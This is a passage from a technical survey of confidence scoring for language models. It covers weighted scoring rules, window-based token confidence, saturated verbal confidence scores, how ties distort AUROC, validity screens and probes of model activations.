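The remedy is to select cases by the forecast rather than the outcome. Of all the days with a 60% forecast of extreme heat, about 60% should turn out extremely hot, and a lower figure would indicate exaggeration. The same distinction applies to confidence scores. The error rate above a cut-off is calculated from answers selected by their score, so a system can lower it only by making fewer errors among its confident answers. The share of errors above the cut-off is calculated from wrong answers only, and a developer could reduce it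 to zero by lowering every score to 0.90, as in Model A, without making the system any better at recognising its mistakes. That share is therefore a poor target for training, though it is useful for planning how many errors will escape review.

Weighted scoring rules offer a way to emphasise extremes without this distortion. Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight for extreme outcomes does not work, because the best strategy is then to shift the forecast towards the outcomes with high weight. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight on the levels $v$ instead:

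$$\int w(v)\,\bigl(F(v)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le v\}\bigr)^2\,dv$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le v\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below $v$ and 0 otherwise. If $w$ is 1 above a high level and 0 below it, the score measures only the forecast's implications for extremes, but it does so every day. A forecast that gives heavy rain a high probability loses points on every dry day. In the table, the extremist forecast ranks last again under the weighted score.

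Weighted scores have limits as well. The ideal and unconditional forecasts have almost the same score in the last column, at 0.018 and 0.019. Lerch and colleagues also compared a bell curve with a heavier-tailed alternative. They found that tests based on weighted scores were often worse at identifying the correct forecast than tests based on ordinary log loss, which uses all the data.

Proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, have a more basic limit. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that under any such rule, a forecast can be wrong about how quickly the probability of ever larger outcomes declines and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) instead divide each of the $k$ largest observations by the next largest observation below them, and score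 only these ratios against the tail that each model predicts. As the sample grows, the cut-off moves further out, so the comparison increasingly depends on the tail alone. The method works only for heavy-tailed quantities such as insurance losses, and users must choose $k$ by finding a range in which the ranking of models is stable. When Bladt and Øhlenschlæger applied it to car-injury claims, dividing the policyholders one way left the ranking of five models unchanged, but dividing them another way changed it, which suggests that the tail differs between groups.

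## Averages within a single answer

The measures so far average over many answers. The score of one long answer is often an average as well, taken over the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an answer has 95 tokens at 0.99 and 5 at 0.40. The geometric mean is

$$\left(0.99^{95}\times 0.40^{5}\right)^{1/100}\approx 0.946$$

An answer with 100 tokens at 0.946 gets the same score, although only the first answer has a weak step. The table compares other ways of summarising these tokens. The five weak tokens are adjacent in the middle of the answer in the first column and evenly spread in the second.

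| Measure | Weak tokens together | Weak tokens spread out | All tokens at 0.946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| Mean of the lowest 10 tokens | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.946 |
| Lowest window of 10 neighbouring tokens | 0.695 | 0.931 | 0.946 |
| Mean of the lowest 10% of windows | 0.721 | 0.931 | 0.946 |

The arithmetic mean is even higher for the answers with weak tokens. A score based on the lowest ten tokens drops wherever the weak tokens occur, while window scores drop mainly when weak tokens cluster. A score based on the last ten tokens would be 0.99 for the first answer, because its weak step comes earlier.

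### Windows and final stretches

Several of these measures come from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied reasoning traces, the text that reasoning models write before they answer. One model wrote roughly 26,000 tokens per trace on a mathematics contest. In a trace that long, a brief drop in confidence has almost no effect on the mean.

Their "token confidence" is not a probability. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens at position $i$:

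$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

The value is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other candidates are then very unlikely. With $k=20$, a top token at 0.99 gives about 7.2 and a top token at 0.40 gives about 3.3, if the other 19 share the rest equally. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute $C_i$ for every token in the trace.
2. Average it over every run of 2,048 consecutive tokens, which gives a series of overlapping windows.
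3. Take the lowest window, or the mean of the lowest 10% of windows, as the score of the trace.
4. Alternatively, skip the windows and average only the last 2,048 tokens, on the grounds that the final steps matter most for the answer.

Fu and colleagues tested the scores by using them in a vote. They had each model answer each question 512 times, kept the 10% of traces with the highest scores, and took a vote among those traces, giving more weight to higher scores. The table shows the average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and dataset.

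| Score used to select and weight traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote of all 512) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Whole trace | 83.9% |
| Lowest 10% of windows | 84.0% |
| Lowest window | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

The plain average alone gains 0.9 of the 1.5 points, and in a contest of 30 problems, one problem is worth 3.3 points. The results also vary widely between models. On one contest, selecting by the whole-trace average cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3%, while selecting by the lowest window kept it at 92.0%. On the same contest, the whole-trace average raised a smaller DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 84.3%, while the lowest window raised it only to 79.0%. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare cases in which the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer.

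A window's score is itself an average, so a few low-confidence tokens barely change it. In a window of 2,048 tokens at 0.99, lowering five of them to 0.40 reduces the geometric mean only from 0.990 to 0.988. The method can therefore find long low-confidence passages but is unlikely to catch a single wrong number. Its clearer advantage is that it saves computation, because a program can check the windows while the model is still writing and stop a trace whose confidence falls too low. On one contest, combining this early stopping with a rule that ends sampling once the answers agree cut the tokens GPT-OSS-120B generated by 84.7%, with accuracy at 97.9% compared with 97.1% for a majority vote.

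AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so their confidence scores can also be averaged over steps. Nine actions at 0.99 and one at 0.30 have a mean of 0.92, even if the low-scoring action deletes the wrong file. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) therefore compares the mean over steps with the minimum, first and last values. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), multiplying the token probabilities of each action was nearly useless, because harder tasks led to longer actions and scores near zero. The probabilities also had to come from a second model, which could not see the hidden reasoning of many commercial models.

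### Learning from the whole trajectory

Using a fixed summary means assuming where the signal is. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to find it. The network's only input is the sequence of $C_i$ values for the last 2,048 tokens, so it has no access to the text of the question, the reasoning or the answer. It learns from traces marked right or wrong and returns a score between 0 and 1.

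The experiments used three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems) and science and mathematics subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 1,200 questions from each, 128 times per question. NeuralConf was trained on 600 of the questions and tested on 300 others. In the table, "top 10%" and "top 90%" are the shares of traces included in the vote.

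| Voting method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Lowest 10% of windows, top 10% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Lowest 10% of windows, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Last 2,048 tokens, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Last 2,048 tokens, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

NeuralConf comes first on all three, but its lead over the best fixed summary is about one question in 300. The paper's error margins cover variation between repeated training runs, but not the choice of questions. NeuralConf also needed tens of thousands of marked traces, while the fixed summaries needed none. Strict selection did badly here, probably because keeping a tenth of 128 traces leaves only 13 votes, compared with 51 in the experiment by Fu and colleagues.

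On confidence AUROC, NeuralConf beat the average of the final stretch at every length tested. On ReClor, a set of logical reading questions with plausible wrong options, both methods were only modestly above chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but NeuralConf worked much better with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A score with a good AUROC may help so little in a vote because the AUROC can come from recognising easy questions, while a vote requires separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured the two abilities separately for five models. One of their scores is the average gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token.

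This score had an AUROC of 0.80 across right and wrong answers from all questions, but only 0.58 for pairs of answers to the same question. Same-question pairs have little effect on the pooled figure because 99% of the pairs in it compare answers to different questions.

The position of the tokens matters too. Confidence over the first 1,000 tokens helped predict which questions a model would tend to get right, but barely helped identify which of its answers to the same question was right. Confidence near the end was more useful for that. With 256 traces per question, an unweighted vote was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.5% when votes were weighted by confidence over the whole trace and 79.7% when they were weighted by confidence over the last 500 tokens.

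Zhou and colleagues also found that digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols have higher certainty than ordinary words, and later pieces of a word have higher certainty than the first. A response full of formulas can therefore score higher than an equally well-reasoned response in prose. Removing the later pieces of words and numbers from the average did not consistently help.

### The spread over alternative answers

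Another approach compares whole answers that the model could have given. If a sentence has three good translations, a model may divide its probability among them, and the best one then gets a low score even though the model has ruled out the bad ones. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, propose two measures for such cases. They generate the 100 most likely sequences the search finds and sort their probabilities $p_1\ge p_2\ge\dots$ The steepness is the ratio of the first to the $k$-th, with $k$ tuned on separate data. The tail thinness is the sum of squares, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1:

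$$\text{steepness}=\frac{p_1}{p_k}, \qquad \text{tail thinness}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^2$$

Here the "tail" consists of the unlikely candidates, not of confidence scores close to 1. With ten candidates and $k=10$, the measures work out as follows:

| Probabilities | Highest | Steepness | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.83 |
| Three at 0.31, seven at 0.01 | 0.31 | 31 | 0.29 |
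| Ten at 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Steepness clearly separates three good translations from ten indistinguishable ones. Tail thinness separates them less well, and in this example it adds little information beyond the highest probability.

Flores and colleagues tested both measures on two older, small models, BART and Flan-T5, by correlating each score with output quality. One of the new measures was best on six of nine datasets for BART and four of nine for Flan-T5. For BART's translations between Russian and English, tail thinness had a correlation of 0.78 and steepness 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. But on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, tail thinness had a correlation of only 0.10, while an older method had 0.30. Tail thinness also performed much like entropy, a standard measure of spread. Some confident translations still got key terms wrong.

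### Wording and fluency

All of these measures treat a low probability as doubt about the answer, but the model may only be divided between different wordings of the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the first token "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "C" 0.13 and "St" 0.12. Together, the tokens that could begin a correct name had about half of the probability. But the most likely token was "Mos", at 0.31, so the model began a wrong answer. If it had written "Saint", the right answer would have started with a lower probability than the wrong one.

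In 500 full-sentence answers from another test, the probability of the token the model wrote separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, even at the point where the answer began. Adding up the probabilities of all correct wordings worked much better, but that requires knowing the correct answer. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning doesn't require knowing it, but takes more compute.

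Minimum scores are especially sensitive to wording. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) score a trace by the mean probability of its least probable 10% of tokens. Among the most frequent of these were "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which a writer could replace without changing the reasoning. Others, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", suggested real difficulty. The lowest 10% still separated right from wrong traces better than larger shares did. But the choice made little difference when ranking nine models by the quality of their most confident reasoning, where the ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with one based on the average over the whole trace.

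*Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a count of the tokens where a second model, reading the same trace, makes sharply different predictions. The score starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. This score had an average ECE of 13.0 percentage points, compared with 39.3 for the geometric mean. But the geometric mean's error was about 42 points both for a model that was right 89% of the time and for one that was right 9% of the time, so the researchers probably tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the figures would differ for an ordinary mix.

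The opposite problem is an error whose tokens have high probability. If a model makes an arithmetic error early on and then works correctly from the wrong number, every later token may be likely. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in the final answers to mathematics problems. On a hard set, Llama 3.2 3B was right 25.8% of the time, but the tokens of its final answers had a mean probability of about 0.98. Averaging over the whole response reduced ECE from 0.725 to 0.636, and the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to unlikely tokens, reduced it to 0.597. Using the whole response helped because small differences between right and wrong responses added up, but the scores remained far too high.

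Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether such scores depend on an answer's logic. Three models wrote ten answers per question, and the researchers picked the answer with the best score. They then recomputed the scores with earlier reasoning steps hidden from the model. Choosing by the new scores lowered average accuracy from 51.8% to 50.0% for Qwen3 8B, from 32.0% to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.4% to 32.1% for Phi-3.5 mini. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency.

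The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. When a much smaller model computed the scores, Qwen's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 52.0% to 32.8%, which suggests that the original scores measured more than fluency. On the same questions, Phi's selected answers were right 21.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a random choice, so removing the logic could do little to lower its accuracy.

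Some wrong answers contain no low-probability token. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents errors with high token probability and little variation in meaning between samples, from models that had the knowledge to answer correctly. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of errors made despite having that knowledge were high-certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. When every token is likely, the lowest window and the final stretch score high, like the average.

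## Language models that give almost every answer a high score

Language models usually state their confidence as one of a few round numbers near the top of the scale. Dai and Wang tested six models on 3,136 questions, made up of exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values on a scale from 0 to 100, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores.

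| Model | Most common score | Share of answers with it | Accuracy of those answers | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 17 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 15 |

In every row, the answers were less accurate than their scores implied. The published shares and accuracies mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of exactly 100 to about 450 wrong answers, roughly 60% of all its errors.

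Other researchers also found that most scores were high. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3 32B labeled about 870 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight different confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and 13,121 of the models' 15,000 scores were 90 or higher.

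Ghosh and colleagues also offered the models a bet on the same questions. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and got zero for passing. Answering has a positive expected value when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. On questions where the models gave a confidence score of 90 or higher, they passed 26.8% of the time. Across all questions, the confidence score had a correlation of −0.07 with the decision to answer and 0.13 with a confidence level picked from five verbal labels. The researchers had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum correlation for treating the three formats as measures of the same thing.

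### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed the scale to see whether the clustering would disappear. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 did not spread the scores out. The middle 90% of Qwen3 30B's scores covered only 3.1% of the new range, or little more than one point. GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 77% of the time on a scale from 0 to 73, although only about a fifth of the numbers on that scale are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, a fifth of Qwen3 30B's scores fell clearly outside the permitted range. The models apparently tend to give certain numbers regardless of what the ends of the scale mean.

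The paper recommends a scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model its best result on "metacognitive efficiency", a ratio meant to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers relative to the model's ability at the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and GPT-5.2's from 0.92 to 0.95. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell, from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini and from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2.

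Two problems weaken the case for that scale. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that the ratio makes sense only for choices between two alternatives. For open-ended questions, researchers calculate its numerator and denominator from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ECE gains also depend heavily on how the bins are defined. On the exam questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each hold the same number of answers.

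Some of the decline measured on the shortened scale, which runs from 60 to 100, may come from how Dai and Wang rescale the scores. They convert all scores to run from 0 to 1 and then apply fixed cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. A stated 95 becomes 0.95 on the usual scale but 0.875 on the shortened one, so it is above the 0.9 cut-off only on the usual scale.

### Seven small models and 524 trivia questions

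Confidence scores are saturated when nearly all of them are at or near the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026) tested seven models for saturation in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. The study was pre-registered, meaning he published his predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines and had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 524 trivia questions and stated its confidence as a percentage after each answer.

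Cacioli predicted that on average more than 60% of scores would be 95 or higher. The average share was 91.7%, and individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. The models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly, so scores this high greatly overstated their accuracy.

He also tried a second prompt with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It produced fewer top scores, but accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt told the models to classify "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, and many of them probably skipped the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether verbal classes would have produced more useful scores.

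The models had information about which answers were likely to be right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* tests three of the same models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on 5,000 trivia questions and scores their answers by average token probability. Those scores had a confidence AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the saturation study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.68, and token probability predicted almost none of the variation in the stated numbers.

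### The validity screen, step by step

Personality questionnaires contain checks for people who answer "true" to everything. Cacioli adapted this idea into a screen for confidence scores, to run before any calibration measure:

1. Count every score of 50 or more as high and every lower score as low. Sort the answers into four cells: high and right, high and wrong, low and right, low and wrong.
2. If the model used fewer than three distinct scores, or if more than 95% of its answers are on the same side of 50, classify the scores as Invalid and stop.
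3. If any cell holds fewer than five answers, classify the data as Insufficient.
4. Record a warning if at least 95% of the answers are on one side.
5. Calculate the share of right answers with low confidence. If it is at least 50%, and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 40%, the scores are Invalid.
6. Calculate the share of wrong answers with high confidence, called L. If it is at least 95%, and the lower end of its interval is above 90%, the scores are Invalid.
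7. Check whether low confidence is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. If the difference exceeds five points and its interval excludes zero, the scores point the wrong way and are Invalid.
8. Report the correlation between confidence and correctness, which does not affect the verdict.

Scores that cross a limit without meeting the interval condition are Indeterminate, and the rest are Valid. All seven models failed at step 2. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave no score below 50 in more than 500 answers, and the other five gave scores of 50 or more to between 94.9% and 98.6% of their wrong answers.

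Failing at a cut-off of 50 shows that 50 is useless as a threshold for these models, but their scores may still be informative. A model that scored every error at 60 and every right answer at 90 would separate them perfectly, yet it would fail at step 2 because all its scores would be above 50. The share of scores at 95 or higher is more direct evidence of saturation.

Cacioli has since revised the screen. The November 2026 version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) drops the automatic failure at step 2 and calls scores Valid only if high confidence is measurably more common among right answers than among wrong ones. It also withdraws the validation that the saturation study cites, in which models that failed the screen had much worse AUROCs. That comparison used the same answers for the screen and the outcome, and the worst result came from 71 declined questions that the software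 had recorded as confident errors. These changes don't affect the 91.7% figure, but they could change the verdict on the model with an L of 94.9%, which is just under the 95% limit in step 6.

The revised paper also shows that the verdict depends heavily on the cut-off. Among 33 models that answered up to 1,500 exam questions, 24 were Invalid at a cut-off of 50, but 28 were Valid at 90. Cacioli now recommends screening at the cut-off a company will use. A model can still pass with an AUROC close to chance (0.5), as Gemma 3 12B did when it was Valid at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505.

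### P(True) and coherence checks

P(True), the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true, can also be high for almost every answer, although it should be less prone to this problem because it isn't limited to round numbers. Müller and colleagues tested it on long answers that open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters gave to science and mathematics questions. Many models put nearly all the probability on "true", with few intermediate scores, and the scores had no meaningful relationship with correctness.

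Müller and colleagues link the collapse to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On multiple-choice questions, many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one answer letter, and P(True) depends on the same kind of label probabilities. The confidence these models stated also clustered near the top of the scale, but agreement among ten sampled answers remained well calibrated.

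One of their summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, can mislead when scores cluster. It gives every non-empty bin the same weight, so a bin with a handful of answers counts as much as one with thousands. The histograms are better evidence of this clustering than the correlations.

Saturated scores can also pass tests of logical consistency for the wrong reason. The probability that two independent statements are both true should equal the product of their probabilities, and a model that always answers 1 satisfies this rule because 1 × 1 = 1. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applied similar checks to two-step questions. Giving the model the answer to the first step makes the second easier, so confidence should not fall. Saturated scores fell on only 4.9% of questions, compared with 31.0% for the SliCK method. But SliCK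 had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for a token-based score.

### How ties affect AUROC

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly, and uses only two scores:

| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 679 | 261 | 72% |
| 0.60 | 21 | 39 | 35% |

The score is 0.95 for 94% of the answers. The answers form 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 12.6% of them, the wrong answer does in 2.6%, and 84.8% are ties. With half credit for ties, the AUROC is 0.126 + 0.424 = 0.55. When a model uses only two scores, the calculation reduces to

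$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_R - f_W)$$

where $f_R$ and $f_W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers with the higher score, here 97% and 87%.

This is how a model can have an AUROC above 0.5 while giving nearly every answer the same score. The few low scores are informative, since 65% of the answers scored 0.60 are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. But a reviewer who checked the 60 answers with that score would find 39 errors and miss the other 261.

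The saturation study's AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 arise in much the same way. If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, 8% of its scores are low and the rest are identical, the AUROC cannot exceed about 0.63, even if every low score belongs to a wrong answer. A higher AUROC requires either more low scores or differences among the high scores, such as between 95 and 100.

The treatment of ties matters enormously for such data. In the example, a program that gave full credit for ties would report an AUROC of 0.97, and one that gave none would report 0.13. Readers can sometimes detect a mistake from published figures. If shares $f_R$ and $f_W$ of the right and wrong answers have the highest possible score, then

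$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - f_W + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f_R f_W$$

because wrong answers at the top can at best tie. By this limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have had an AUROC above 0.64 on any of Dai and Wang's three datasets, but they report an average of 0.79. Qwen3 30B's limit is 0.71, and they report 0.74. Either the AUROCs or the shares at the top must be wrong, and full credit for ties is one possible explanation.

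Ties also distort the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of those with low scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five kinds of confidence score by the area under this curve. Agreement among four samples ranked first, at 0.808, when straight lines joined the points, but last, at 0.683, when steps did. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects every answer. If most answers share the top score, a straight line from that group to the end point adds area for high accuracies that no threshold can achieve.

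### Recalibration cannot break a tie

If two answers both have a score of 0.95, a recalibration function has to give them the same new score. The best it can do is replace each score with the accuracy of the answers that received it. In the example, 0.95 becomes 0.72 and 0.60 becomes 0.35. ECE falls from 0.23 to 0, while the AUROC stays at 0.55.

The new scores are still an improvement. A user who sees 0.72 knows to expect errors, and a company with a threshold of 0.95 will no longer act on 261 wrong answers without checking them. But the company will also have to check the 679 right answers from the same group.

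Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern in real data, using the models' verbal labels on 842 questions, 28% of which the models had answered correctly. After recalibration, the labels had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among ten answers. However, the recalibrated scores stayed at or below 0.50 in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. The labels also had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), which measures how far the accuracy of each score group departs from overall accuracy.

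Separating tied answers requires another source of information. Merdjanovska and colleagues use the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. If $P_1(d)$ and $P_2(d)$ are the probabilities of digit $d$ in the tens and units places, the new score is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_1(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_2(d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95, but the tens digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the units digit had a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0. The score becomes 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. The formula covers only two-digit numbers, so a stated 100 needs separate treatment.

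The method raised the number of distinct scores from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. On the film reviews, one threshold on the original scores declined 23.6% of the sentences and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold declined 39.7%. With the new scores, declining 28.1% was enough to reach 98%. But average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the new distinctions did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

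### Larger models and other prompts

The saturation study tested small models with one short prompt asking for a percentage and one set of trivia questions. Cacioli also had the models always write the most likely next token. If a model gives "95" a probability of 55% and "80" a probability of 45%, it will write 95 every time. Random sampling would vary the scores but not remove the preference for round numbers. When Dai and Wang sampled GPT-5.2's scores at random, 88% were still multiples of five.

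Many larger models do better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) includes data from the 33 models that answered the exam questions. The typical model gave a score of 90 or more to 91% of its answers, but AUROCs ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which almost always gave a score of 100, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Size alone does not explain the differences, since OpenAI's open-weight model with 20 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.793, while the larger Gemma 3 27B had only 0.565.

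A new model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor and still give its wrong answers high scores. The atlas follows the questions that an older model got wrong with a score of at least 70. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of the 80 such errors made by Opus 4.1, and the mean score on the rest fell from 89 to 81. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the 321 made by Gemma 3 27B, but scores on the rest fell by less than three points. It also made 32 new errors, with a mean score of 91. Both newer models had a higher AUROC, but Gemma's improvement came mainly from making fewer errors.

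In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli reanalysed earlier data on 11 models, 10 benchmarks and 17 ways of asking for confidence. At a cut-off of 90, the share of model and benchmark combinations that failed the screen also depended on the prompt, ranging from 19% to 60%.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement about a described scene was to be true, not whether their own answers were right. The models gave five probability estimates with weights, and Jhang took the weighted average. Compared with asking for a single number, this cut the share of estimates that were at most 5 or at least 95 from 25.2% to 14.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 42.0% to 4.9% for the small model OLMo 2 7B.

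The less extreme numbers were not necessarily more informative, because an average of several guesses can look more cautious simply by lying closer to the middle. Jhang also gave the models new evidence and measured how far their estimates moved in the right direction. With five estimates instead of one, OLMo's average movement dropped from 20.0 to 6.3 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol's dropped only from 25.3 to 22.8.

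A score that is always high can be well calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 95.1% of the exam questions, so a constant score of 0.95 would have been almost perfectly calibrated there, but it wouldn't have helped identify the 74 errors. On the trivia questions, the same score would have overstated accuracy by about 20 to 35 percentage points.

### Checks before calculating calibration

Four simple checks reveal saturation before anyone calculates ECE or AUROC:

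1. **Histogram.** Plot the raw scores with one bar for each value, because wide bins can hide a spike at exactly 95 or 100. A spike can also come from the software. In the first version of the atlas, 980 of the 1,500 scores for OpenAI's model with 120 billion parameters were exactly 50, a default that the program inserted when it found no number. Its AUROC was 0.530 with these values and 0.800 without them.
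2. **Number of distinct values.** Report it together with the share of the most common value. A model with eight distinct scores offers at most eight useful thresholds, whatever the length of the scale.
3. **Share at the ceiling.** State the cut-off, such as 95 or higher, and compare the accuracy of those answers with their scores. A share of 94% is reasonable if those answers are right 95% of the time, but not if they are right 72% of the time.
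4. **Scores of the errors alone.** Count how many errors lie above the threshold that the system will use, and give the total number of errors. By Cacioli's calculation, showing that a model keeps high confidence on more than 90% of its errors takes at least 35 errors if all of them score high, and 139 if 95% do. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 700 questions to make 35 errors and about 2,800 to make 139.

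## Where inflated confidence comes from

A model could give wrong answers high scores because nothing inside it distinguishes them from right ones, or because something does but barely affects the score it writes. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models by examining the calculations behind each token. For each token, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at a single token. The activations after the last layer determine the probability of each possible next token.

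### What probes can read

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind takes the activations $h$ at one layer and one token and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on answers they have already marked right or wrong, and leave the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction, and the probe's score rises as the activations lie further along it.

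In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) compared probes with other scores for Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli trained the probes on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Score | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of probabilities for the first token | 0.701 |
| Probe, first layer | 0.619 |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.837 |
| Probe, last layer | 0.805 |

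The stated scores were close to chance because 97.7% of them were at or near the top of the scale. The activations contained far more information about which answers were right. The gap can be smaller in larger models. In Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and average token probability 0.75, according to Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

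Probes have an advantage in this comparison because they are trained on graded answers and stated confidence is not. But they may work less well on unfamiliar material. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness as a central challenge. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from activations at tokens where changing those activations had no effect on the stated score.

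### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one direction that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. They used base models (models without instruction tuning) with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the first direction, they had a model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. For the second, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without having it try, and trained a probe to predict the number it stated.

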